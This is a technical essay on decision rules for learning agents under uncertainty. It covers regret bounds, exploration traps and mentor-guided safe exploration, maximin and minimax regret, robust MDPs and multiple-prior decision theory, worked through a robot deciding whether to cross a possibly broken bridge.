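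Recoverability is a strict condition under geometric discounting. Suppose an agent can always return to the best state in three steps that earn nothing, and then earns 1 at every step. With γ = 0.8, the agent loses about 49% of its future value during the return, whichever step it starts from. If the weight at step t is e^(−√t)/√t instead, the loss falls to about 1.5% at step 10,000 and 0.15% at step 1,000,000. No form of discounting helps an agent that can't return at all, such as a robot that has fallen through a broken bridge.

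Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have large regret, because discounting makes it short-sighted. For example, suppose it can take a reward of 1 for 14 steps and nothing afterwards, or 0.9 at every step forever. With γ = 0.8, the first option has a normalized discounted value of 0.96 and the second 0.9, so the agent chooses the first and loses 0.9 at every step after the 14th.

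### The best possible rate, if the prior is right

Much sharper results are possible if the environment resets regularly. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, study MDPs divided into episodes. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one MDP from its posterior and follows the best policy for it until the episode ends. Their bound on the agent's total expected regret is

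√(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps in an episode and K is the number of episodes. Each reward is between 0 and 1, and the rules of the MDP may differ from one step of an episode to the next. The smaller term is proportional to S²AH² and, apart from logarithms, does not grow with K.

With 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps per episode and a million episodes, the bound's main term is 50,000 if we ignore constants and logarithms, or 0.05 per episode out of a possible reward of 5. No algorithm has a better rate under the worst prior, so the bound is *minimax optimal* for large K. Other algorithms and modified versions of posterior sampling had already reached this rate. For the plain version, earlier proofs gave weaker bounds or required different parts of the prior to be independent. Goo and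 Hong allow any prior, including one in which observing one transition changes the agent's beliefs about all the others.

The proof starts from the fact that, given what the agent has seen before an episode, the true MDP and the one it draws have the same probability distribution. Their best values are therefore equal on average. Since the agent follows the best policy for the drawn MDP, its expected regret is how much higher that policy's value is, on average, in the drawn MDP than in the true one. The rest of the proof bounds this difference by comparing both MDPs with the frequencies the agent has observed.

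This symmetry depends on the true MDP being drawn from the agent's own prior, and the bound holds for "any prior" only under that condition. The bound is also an average over possible MDPs, so an MDP with a weight of 1% could have a hundred times the average regret. In the example, that would be 5 million, which is all the reward available in a million episodes. So the result doesn't guarantee low regret for an agent with a wrong prior.

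### What happens to an agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent in an environment without resets has to try everything. Their *No Heaven* assumption is that the true environment never offers the agent a future of nearly maximal reward. Under this assumption, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability one, carry out every computable plan that lasts a fixed number of steps infinitely often in every recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

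Suppose instead that the agent carried out the plan only ten times. Another computable environment behaves identically until the agent carries out the plan an eleventh time, then gives maximal reward forever. Since the agent never tries the plan an eleventh time, it can't tell the two environments apart. It would miss the maximal reward in the second, so it wouldn't be strongly optimal there.

If one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. The only alternative the theorem allows is that the agent becomes what Cohen and colleagues call *incapacitated*, meaning that it no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself. They argue that this would mean a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world. A slightly weaker version of the result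 holds for weakly optimal agents. All the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that both of their definitions count an agent as optimal even in a "hell" state with no exit. The future-value version of self-optimization does the same for a robot in the river. An agent that converges may therefore have learned to act optimally in a state it can't recover from.

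From this point of view, AIXI's failure to keep exploring looks more reasonable. As a child, one member of Cohen's team wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An agent that has to rule out every such possibility has to take risks like that jump.

The result depends on the environment class. In the original bridge class, a robot can inspect the bridge and become optimal without falling in, because no environment in the class has a reward hidden behind a broken bridge. A designer who knows enough to restrict the class in this way can avoid the problem. If the class contains every computable environment, exploration thorough enough to overcome any prior will also find any trap that stays within reach.

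### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, *Mentee*, that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee keeps beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and it hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Otherwise, it follows the mixture-optimal policy. If the horizon is bounded and Mentee's model classes contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy, Mentee's future value eventually reaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control goes to zero.

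Mentee was tested on 10 × 10 grids in which about a fifth of the cells were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed the mentor as well as BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe, however. It may still destroy itself when acting on its own beliefs if they generalize badly.

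*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with a pessimistic counterpart to the optimistic agent. It collects the most probable environments until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level β, then picks the policy whose lowest value among them is highest. If the robot gives a weight of 0.9 to a sound bridge and β is 0.85, it considers only that environment and crosses. If β is 0.95, it also considers the broken bridge. Crossing then has a lowest value of 0, inspecting 0.4 and the road 0.5, so the robot takes the road.

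To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its posterior. It asks when the modeled mentor's policy would have a value in that environment that exceeds the agent's own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever every available policy has a pessimistic value of zero. As with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of asking goes to zero.

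It also has a safety guarantee that Mentee lacks. Let E be any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident, and let μ_E be an environment that is identical to the true one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time without the mentor choosing the action is at most

(1 − β) ÷ w(μ_E)

The designers don't have to think of E, as long as the class contains μ_E. Until E happens, μ_E makes the same predictions as the true environment, so observations can't lower its weight relative to the true environment's. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the environments the agent considers, and any policy that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of zero.

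The same kind of environment kept AIXI on a foolish policy under the dogmatic prior. Here, the risk of zero reward discourages the agent from doing anything unprecedented, and the mentor shows it which actions are worth taking.

The bound requires extreme pessimism if μ_E is complex. With w(μ_E) = 2^(−30), keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be within about 10^(−11) of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true environment has a much larger weight when the agent takes over. They give no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and computing the agent's policy is feasible only for very simple classes.

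### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Other researchers avoid priors over environments and assume that similar situations call for similar actions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees a new situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes the probabilities, only the mentor's answers.

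Under an assumption called *local generalization*, the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a nearby one, with an error at most proportional to the distance between them. This doesn't guarantee the agent's safety if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose the situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and the correct action in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. Each wrong action may carry a risk of only a few in 100,000, but the agent takes so many that its chance of survival is roughly 1 in 100,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

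The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm in the 2024 paper follows a standard learning method, but asks for help occasionally at random and whenever the situation is too far from those in which it has seen the mentor take the action it intends. As the number of steps grows, its chance of survival approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero.

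The agent's added risk and how often it asks the mentor for help both depend heavily on the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for one feature and a million steps allow a survival chance about 0.01 below the mentor's and questions on 10% of steps. With ten features, those figures rise to 0.52 and 72%.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward. Their MDPs can have infinitely many states, some mistakes are irreversible, and nothing resets the agent. Under similar assumptions, the agent's regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero. Regret here is the difference between the rewards the mentor and the agent would earn from the same starting state, each following its own path. Any reward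 the agent loses by falling into a trap therefore counts toward its regret, whereas the definitions of asymptotic optimality don't count this loss.

A mentor who knows the answer also resolves the earlier forced choice between going left and going right, because the agent only has to ask once. Plaut and colleagues don't require the mentor to be optimal, but they judge the agent only against the mentor. If the robot's guide always takes the road, the robot has no regret by this measure when it does the same, even if the bridge is sound.

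The 2025 paper contrasts this with an earlier result by Kosoy, whose agent can surpass an imperfect mentor. That agent eventually earns the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and always has some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy's proof assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment. Under these conditions, the robot could learn to cross a sound bridge from a guide who occasionally crosses it, but not from one who never does.

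## What does planning for the worst case do instead?

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent still needs a prior to select the environments whose worst case it considers. The classical worst-case rules do without one. Given a class of environments ν, Wald's rule, maximin value, picks the policy π with the highest

min over ν of V(π, ν)

Savage's rule, minimax regret, picks the policy with the lowest

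max over ν of [V⋆(ν) − V(π, ν)]

| Policy | Regret if sound | Regret if broken | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Take the road | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inspect, then choose | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Inspect with probability 5/6, cross with probability 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Maximin value selects the road, which guarantees 0.5. Randomizing cannot raise this guarantee, because no policy earns more than 0.5 at a broken bridge. If the robot must choose a single row, minimax regret selects inspection, with a largest regret of 0.2. A robot that optimizes for the mixture with a weight of 0.8 on "sound" would cross, so each rule selects a different action.

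Randomizing does improve the regret guarantee. Inspecting leads to more regret at a sound bridge than at a broken one, and crossing occasionally reduces the difference. If the robot crosses with probability p and otherwise inspects, its regret is 0.2(1 − p) at a sound bridge and 0.1 + 0.4p at a broken one. Both equal 1/6 when p = 1/6.

### The minimax theorem

Theorists often describe these rules as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent who chooses the environment. If the agent announces its policy first, the opponent picks the worst environment for that policy. The opponent can instead go first by announcing a prior over environments, and the agent then picks the policy that is best on average under that prior. The agent does at least as well going second, because it knows the prior when it chooses its policy.

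The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, gives conditions under which the order makes no difference:

max over π of min over w of Σ w(ν) V(π, ν) = min over w of max over π of Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

The left side is the maximin value, because the lowest average the opponent can produce is the value in the single worst environment. The same equation holds for regret with the maxima and minima swapped.

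Kleine Buening and colleagues prove both versions for a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a fixed finite horizon and known rewards. The agent then has finitely many deterministic policies, and a randomized policy is equivalent to drawing one of them at random. The average value is therefore linear in the agent's probabilities and in the opponent's weights, as von Neumann's theorem requires.

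The theorem can fail if the agent is not allowed to randomize. At the bridge, the best deterministic policy has a worst-case regret of 0.2, but if the robot is told the prior before choosing a policy, it can always keep its average regret to at most 1/6. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that the game over deterministic policies generally has no common value. They leave open whether the theorem extends to uncountable families of priors.

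### The least favourable prior

The opponent would announce the *least favourable prior*, the one under which the best policy does worst. When policies are judged by value, this is the prior that makes the highest achievable average value as low as possible. At the bridge, any weight on "sound" up to 1/4 is least favourable, because the best average is then 0.5, which the road gives, and at higher weights the best average is higher.

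The least favourable prior for regret makes the lowest achievable average regret as high as possible. If w is the weight on "sound", that lowest average is 0.5w, from taking the road, when w is below 1/4; 0.1 + 0.1w, from inspecting, when w is between 1/4 and 2/3; and 0.5(1 − w), from crossing, when w is above 2/3. The least favourable prior is therefore w = 2/3, where the lowest average regret peaks at 1/6.

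A maximin robot thus behaves like an averaging robot that treats the bridge as probably broken, and a minimax-regret robot behaves like one that gives the bridge a 2/3 probability of being sound. Neither probability is an estimate of the bridge's condition. If γ were 0.9 instead of 0.8, inspection would reduce the later reward by a tenth rather than a fifth, and the least favourable weight for regret would rise from 2/3 to 9/11, even though the discount factor has no bearing on whether the bridge is sound. The worst-case rules therefore choose a prior too, but they derive it from the rewards and the list of environments, so a designer who adds an environment may change the prior without meaning to.

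This prior need not be uniform. Kleine Buening and colleagues looked for the worst-case prior in a two-armed bandit where each arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the prior they found put slightly more weight than a uniform prior on probabilities near 0 and 1. With more arms or a higher discount factor, its weight shifted towards the middle.

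Least favourable priors are also useful in proofs. No policy can guarantee less regret than the lowest average regret achievable under a given prior. This holds even where the minimax theorem fails, so one hard prior is enough to rule out a guarantee. The benchmark for posterior sampling comes from such an argument. Goo and Hong add that not every prior is hard, so an agent with good grounds for an easier one can expect to do better than the worst-case rate.

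### Why a best reply to that prior is not enough

Giving the least favourable prior to an ordinary averaging planner may not produce the best worst-case policy, because other policies can tie with it under that prior. At w = 2/3, inspecting, crossing and every mixture of the two have an average regret of 1/6. The planner could therefore return "cross", whose regret at a broken bridge is 0.5, three times the minimax figure. The same can happen with value. At w = 1/4, the road and inspection have the same average value, but inspection guarantees only 0.4.

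For any prior, at least one deterministic policy is a best reply, and many planners search only among deterministic policies. The minimax-regret policy at the bridge is not deterministic. It must be a best reply, and the opponent must also be unable to raise the policy's regret by changing the prior. The mixture of 5/6 and 1/6 meets this second condition because its regret is the same in both environments.

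Algorithms for the problem therefore adjust the policy and the prior together. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) is an early treatment, and Kleine Buening and colleagues gave two methods in 2023. The first alternates between small steps that improve the policy under the current prior and small steps that shift the prior towards environments where the policy has high regret. The second is for finite sets of MDPs and needs a planner that can solve the averaging problem exactly. It tries a prior, computes the best policy for it, and uses that policy to rule out priors that cannot be least favourable. With high probability, each round removes at least a third of the remaining space of priors.

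The first method was tested on MDPs with five states and two actions over 1,000 steps. Across six priors, the approximate minimax policy was more robust than the policies that do best under the uniform prior and under the approximate worst-case prior. With infinitely many possible MDPs, though, the method is not guaranteed to find the true minimax solution.

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) applied the same idea to an agent with an unknown partner, treating each possible partner as a different environment. They trained policies against nine kinds of partner in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets 4 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

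| Training rule | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin value | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Highest average, uniform prior | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |

Each rule did best by its own measure. The maximin policy's regret was so large because its training concentrated on a partner that always defects. It had almost no experience of cooperative partners and responded badly to them. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could match the maximin policy's worst score and do better with every other partner.

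The results were different in a harder cooking game with neural-network policies. On an outside set of test partners, maximin training had the highest worst-case score (225, against 149 for minimax regret and 106 for the uniform prior) and also the lowest worst-case regret. This may be partly because Villin and colleagues had to estimate the best possible score with each partner to compute regret. They also made both maximin and minimax regret training draw a random scenario 5% of the time, which may have helped maximin by keeping its policy from training on one bad partner alone.

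### What happens in large classes

Suppose a designer adds to the bridge class one environment where every reward is 0 whatever the robot does. Every policy now has a lowest value of 0, so all policies tie under maximin value. Kleine Buening and colleagues call such maximin solutions absurd and prefer regret for this reason. No policy can do better than 0 in the new environment, so all policies have zero regret there and the minimax-regret choice stays the same. The class of all computable environments also contains such an environment, so by maximin value AIXI ties with an agent that repeats one action forever.

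Minimax regret has its own difficulty in large classes, where its guarantee can be weak. In a version of the earlier left-or-right choice with n actions and n environments, the first move fixes all later rewards, and each environment has a different right action. Under equal weights, every policy averages 1/n, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 1 − 1/n. Choosing uniformly at random achieves this bound. With 100 actions, the minimax regret is 0.99. The rule still selects a policy, but its guarantee is hardly better than that of always choosing the same action, which has a largest regret of 1.

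More data does not necessarily help if the class of possible environments has no structure. In *Policy Learning with Weak Signals*, Koch, Chou and colleagues (2026) study a company that must decide, for each of many groups of users, whether to introduce a change. The company has one noisy estimate of the effect per group, and the true effects are about as small as the noise. They prove that the minimax regret equals the highest average regret that any prior makes unavoidable. Introducing the change wherever the estimate is positive achieves this minimax regret.

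If the possible effects are large enough, this regret is about 0.17 standard errors by their formula. It is greatest when the effect is about three quarters of a standard error in size. Misjudging the sign of a smaller effect does less harm, and the company seldom misjudges the sign of a larger one. The figure stays at 0.17 regardless of the number of groups, because the company can't learn about one group from another's results. If similar groups respond similarly, the company can average over neighbouring groups, and worst-case regret then goes to zero as the number of groups grows. In the simplest case, with one feature describing each group, multiplying the number of groups by a thousand cuts the regret to about a tenth.

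### Robust Markov decision processes

Most practical work on maximin value concerns MDPs whose transition probabilities are uncertain. In a *robust MDP*, the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, called the *uncertainty set*, and looks for the policy with the highest value under the worst member of that set. Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the standard theory in 2005. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973.

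In an ordinary MDP, planners use the *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state as the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the states it leads to. The robust version takes the worst transition probabilities for each action before comparing the actions. If U(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities after action a in state s, r(s, a) is the reward, and V(s) is the optimal worst-case value from state s, then

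V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [(1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)]

A planner can start from any guess for V, compute the right side for every state, and use the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.8, 21 rounds reduce it to less than 1% of its original size.

This method assumes *rectangularity*, meaning that the probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. The form in the equation also assumes that the probabilities for different actions within a state don't restrict each other. A looser form, *s-rectangularity*, drops this second assumption but keeps the first.

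Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot to one of four rivers at random, and a storm has broken exactly one of their four bridges. If the robot always tries to cross the bridge, it earns 1.0 at three rivers and 0 at the fourth, for an average of 0.75 whichever bridge is broken. No policy has a better guarantee. But a planner that considers each river separately finds that any of the bridges could be the broken one. It in effect plans for all four to be broken, though the storm broke only one, so it sends the robot by road everywhere and guarantees only 0.5.

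Keeping such links in the model makes planning much harder. Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément shows with a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues. In the proof, the agent has no choices and earns a reward only in its starting state. The opponent chooses the transition probabilities along the arrows of a given network, and the probabilities leading into each state must sum to one, which links all the states. The opponent does the most harm by leading the agent through every other state exactly once before it returns, because this keeps the agent away for as long as possible. Deciding whether the network contains such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard hard problem in computer science.

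Rectangularity makes the problem easier, though exact solutions may still take a lot of computation. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies whether some policy has a worst-case value above a given threshold when linear inequalities define the uncertainty set. If the uncertainty is independent for each state and action, a computer can check a proposed policy in polynomial time, and a standard method finds the best policy in polynomial time for any fixed discount factor. For s-rectangular sets, Pérez proves only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to answer the question. The best policy may also have to randomize in that case. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, it takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. An algorithm that ran in polynomial time for every discount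 factor would also solve parity games in polynomial time, and whether that is possible is a long-standing open question.

### Why robust policies are too cautious

Rectangularity can make a policy too cautious, as with the four rivers, because it adds combinations of bad luck that the designer never thought possible. Grand-Clément describes some models that link states by building all the transition probabilities from a few unknown distributions. These models are tractable if each reward depends only on the current state and action. But their worst case is the same as if the states and actions were independent, so the links don't make the policy any less cautious.

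The standard theory also removes the benefit of learning. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which one always leads to a good state and which to a bad one. Choosing at random every time guarantees half of the available reward. An agent with memory can choose at random once, see where it ends up and pick the right action from then on. With γ = 0.8, this guarantees 82%.

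For s-rectangular sets, however, the theorem that lets planners ignore the agent's history requires the uncertainty set to be convex. A convex set that contains both environments also contains one in which each action leads to the good state half the time, with a new random draw at every step. No policy can earn more than half of the reward in that environment, so memory no longer improves the guarantee. The robust planner therefore plans for a bridge that holds on half of all crossings, even when the designer knows that the bridge's condition is fixed.

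Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The wind around a drone does not depend on the drone's control policy, so treating the wind as an opponent may be too conservative. They also show that planning for the worst case can fail to distinguish better policies from worse ones. In their example, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability x and another with probability 2x, where x lies somewhere between 0 and 0.5. If x is 0, neither action earns anything, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and counts as optimal, even though the second action is better for every other x.

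The earlier problem of zero weights recurs here: the least favourable prior puts all its weight on x = 0, so optimizing for it does not rule out a dominated policy. Abate and colleagues propose choosing, among the policies with the best worst-case value, one that no other policy dominates. They prove that such a policy always exists for s-rectangular sets, and their algorithm finds one with little extra computation.

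The rule only breaks ties, and it may not break all of them. If the bridge class includes the environment that never gives any reward, then crossing, taking the road, and inspecting before choosing all have a worst-case value of 0, and none dominates another. The designer then needs another reason to choose among them.

Robust MDPs offer an easily interpreted guarantee. If a designer estimates the uncertainty set from data by a method that captures the true transition probabilities 95% of the time, the robust policy earns at least its calculated worst-case value with probability at least 95%. The designer needs no prior over the set. The guaranteed value can be low, but it doesn't depend on the true environment being typical.

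### Objections to maximin value

A payment can change a maximin agent's choice even if the agent's choice doesn't affect the payment. Suppose an insurer pays the robot's owner 0.5 if the bridge is broken, whatever the robot does. When the bridge is broken, crossing is now worth 0.5, the road 1.0 and inspecting 0.9. The lowest values become 0.5 for crossing, 0.5 for the road and 0.8 for inspecting, so a maximin robot that had taken the road now inspects. The payment raises every policy's average by the same amount and leaves every regret unchanged, so it doesn't change the choice under the other two rules. With the insurance, the best possible value is 1.0 in both environments. Regret is therefore 1 minus value, which makes minimax regret and maximin value equivalent.

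A defender of maximin can reply that the change makes sense if the owner cares about the total, since someone insured against a broken bridge has less to fear from one. Villin and colleagues recommend maximin for cases where the outcome must not fall below some threshold, such as surgery, where the aim is to avoid casualties. If the robot's owner goes bankrupt at anything under 0.5, the road is the right choice, because the extra reward from crossing a sound bridge doesn't justify the risk that the bridge is broken.

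Without such a threshold, the rule is hard to defend in the bridge example. If the robot takes the road instead of inspecting the bridge, it gets 0.3 less when the bridge is sound and 0.1 more when it is broken. An averaging robot would take the road only if it thought the bridge was at least three times as likely to be broken as sound. The maximin robot takes the road whatever the evidence, as long as a broken bridge remains possible.

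### Objections to minimax regret

A policy's regret depends on which other policies are available, because they determine the best possible value. Suppose a salvage company offers the robot a contract that is worth 1.0 if the bridge is broken and 0 if it is sound, and the robot must accept or refuse before doing anything else. The best possible value at a broken bridge rises from 0.5 to 1.0. If the robot must choose a single row, its largest regret is now 0.6 for inspecting, 0.5 for the road and 1.0 for the contract. The offer therefore makes the robot switch from inspecting to the road, even though the robot refuses the contract.

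The problem remains if the robot may randomize. Adding a contract worth only 0.6 at a broken bridge raises the regret of inspection there to 0.2, which equals its regret at a sound bridge. The robot, which previously crossed one time in six, now always inspects, even though it never accepts the contract. The other two rules compare policies by their averages or by their lowest values. Each comparison uses only the rows of the two policies being compared, so adding another option can't reverse their ranking.

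One reply is that regret is supposed to measure missed opportunities, and the contract creates a new opportunity. It also helps if the problem fixes the set of policies in advance, for example as everything the robot can physically do, because then nobody can change the result by adding an option.

In practice, though, a policy's estimated regret depends on what the designer can compute. Villin and colleagues estimated the best possible score with each partner by training a separate agent for that partner. A better training run for one partner would have raised that estimate and every policy's regret with that partner, which could have changed the policy they selected. Maximin value does not require these estimates.

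### Giving up a little of the guarantee

Following either rule can also mean ignoring the evidence altogether. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) considers a policy-maker, such as a central bank, who uses one or more instruments to bring outcomes like inflation and unemployment close to their targets. The policy-maker has only noisy estimates of the instruments' effects, and the loss is the squared distance between the outcomes and their targets.

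The usual approach treats the estimates as exact, but its expected loss can be infinite. If an instrument appears to have almost no effect, this approach uses an enormous amount of it, so a small error in the estimate can cause a large loss. With more than one target, doing nothing is the only policy that minimizes worst-case loss, regardless of the data. If there is also more than one instrument, doing nothing is the only minimax-regret policy as well. The possible environments include ones where the instruments are so badly matched to the targets that any response to the data just adds noise.

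Montiel Olea and colleagues nevertheless recommend acting on the data. Their preferred policy is optimal on average under a very spread-out prior, so it responds less strongly when the estimates are noisy. With one instrument and at least two targets, its worst-case loss is at most 10.4% above the minimum. As the data improve, its actions approach those of a policy-maker who knows the true effects. Doing nothing can never benefit from better data, so choosing it to avoid the extra 10% of worst-case loss could increase the loss by far more than 10% in favourable conditions.

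A designer can make this exchange explicit by setting a floor for the worst case and maximizing the average above it. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed this approach for statistics in 1952. Suppose the robot gives equal weights to the two bridges. With a floor of 0.5, it must take the road, which averages 0.5. With a floor of 0.45, it can toss a fair coin to choose between the road and inspecting, which averages 0.55. With a floor of 0.4, it can always inspect, which averages 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.4, each 0.01 taken off the floor therefore adds 0.01 to the average. If the weight on "sound" were 0.8, it would add 0.022.

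## What if no single prior is credible, or the true environment is not in the class?

A floor on the worst case still leaves the designer needing an exact prior for the average. Suppose an engineer's records suggest that between 50% and 90% of bridges like the robot's are sound, depending on which bridges count as similar. Nothing in the records favours 0.8 over 0.6. Instead of picking one number, the designer can give the robot the whole range as a set of priors, C. The *lower expected value* of a policy is its lowest average value under any prior in the set:

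min over w in C of Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

The robot then picks the policy whose lower expected value is highest.

| Weights allowed on "sound" | Cross | Take the road | Inspect, then choose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.72 | Cross |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Inspect |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Road |

With a single prior, this is the averaging rule. With every possible prior, it is maximin value. The designer can choose anything in between.

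In this table, only the lower end of the range matters, because none of the three policies does better when the bridge is broken than when it is sound. The robot with the range from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore acts like an averaging robot with a weight of 0.5. With other payoffs, the upper end can matter too. If the owner has the insurance from the previous section, which pays 0.5 when the bridge is broken, the worst weight is 0.5 for crossing and 0.9 for taking the road.

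### Why anyone would use a set of priors

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball typically don't care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A.

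No single prior produces these preferences. Someone who is indifferent between red and black in urn B must give each a probability of one half, which makes the two urns equally good. A set of priors can produce them if the person judges each bet by its lowest expected value across the set. If the probability of black in urn B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, that value is $30 for either bet on urn B, against $50 for urn A.

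Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when the person maximizes lower expected value for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. Most of the axioms, such as transitivity, are standard. The distinctive one is *uncertainty aversion*: if someone is indifferent between two options, tossing a coin to choose between them must be at least as good as either. In urn B, a coin toss between betting on red and betting on black wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $30.

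The usual independence axiom rules out such a gain from hedging, because it requires that mixing two options with any third option never changes which is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same result in every state of the world.

The theorem shows that the rule is coherent for a single decision, but it doesn't determine which set a designer should use. The choice of endpoints can matter as much as the choice of a prior did. If the lower end of the robot's range drops from 0.26 to 0.24, the robot switches from inspecting to taking the road.

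### Plans that reverse after an observation

An agent with a set of priors can regret its plan when an expected observation arrives, whereas an averaging agent never does. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) shows this with an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent considers every probability of red from 1/4 to 5/12, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 minus that of red.

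Before the agent bets on black or red, someone tells it whether the ball is yellow. A yellow ball pays 0 in one version of the problem and 1 in the other, whatever the bet. The table gives each bet's lower expected value at the start and after the agent hears "not yellow" and updates every prior by Bayes' rule.

| Bet | At the start | After "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black, yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
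| Red, yellow pays 0 | 1/4 | 3/7 |
| Black, yellow pays 1 | 7/12 | 4/9 |
| Red, yellow pays 1 | 2/3 | 3/7 |

When yellow pays 1, the agent plans to bet on red, because red and yellow together make up exactly two thirds of the balls. Yellow hedges against there being few red balls. If the agent hears "not yellow", its updated priors rule out yellow and the hedge is lost, so it bets on black instead. It changes its bet even though it had fully allowed for this announcement when it made the plan.

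Restricting the set of priors can prevent such reversals. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) proves that updating each prior separately keeps plans consistent if and only if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of one prior's probabilities for the next observation with other priors' probabilities for what follows it. The condition resembles rectangularity in robust Markov decision processes and has a similar drawback.

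To make the urn's set rectangular, the agent has to combine, for example, the lowest probability of yellow with the highest conditional probability of black. The probability of black then ranges from 0.26 to 0.43, even though the agent knows that it is exactly 1/3. With this larger set, the agent prefers black from the start when yellow pays 1 (0.58 against 0.57). Its plan is now consistent, but only because it no longer uses the known probability of black, which had made red attractive.

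Hanany and Klibanoff instead keep the original set and update only some of its members, chosen according to the bets on offer and the agent's plan. In the urn problem, an agent could keep a single prior that makes black and red equally likely after "not yellow". But if the agent is also offered a third bet that pays 19/36 on both black and red, then to stick to its plans it must give black a probability of at least 19/36 when yellow pays 0 and at most 17/36 when yellow pays 1. No single set of updated beliefs works in both cases.

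The agent's choice after the announcement therefore depends on what a yellow ball would have paid, although the ball isn't yellow. Under the opposite principle, which economists call *consequentialism*, only what can still happen should affect the choice. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, explain that people averse to unknown probabilities must generally give up either consequentialism or consistent plans. In their experiment with a similar urn, most participants with this aversion kept to consequentialism.

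### What the posterior does when the truth is missing

Using a set of priors avoids committing to one weighting of the environments, but the true environment still has to be in the class. Suppose the robot waits near the bridge and listens during gusts of wind. As before, its class contains a sound bridge that creaks in 20% of gusts and a broken one that creaks in 60%. The real bridge is sound but has a loose handrail, so it creaks in 50% of gusts.

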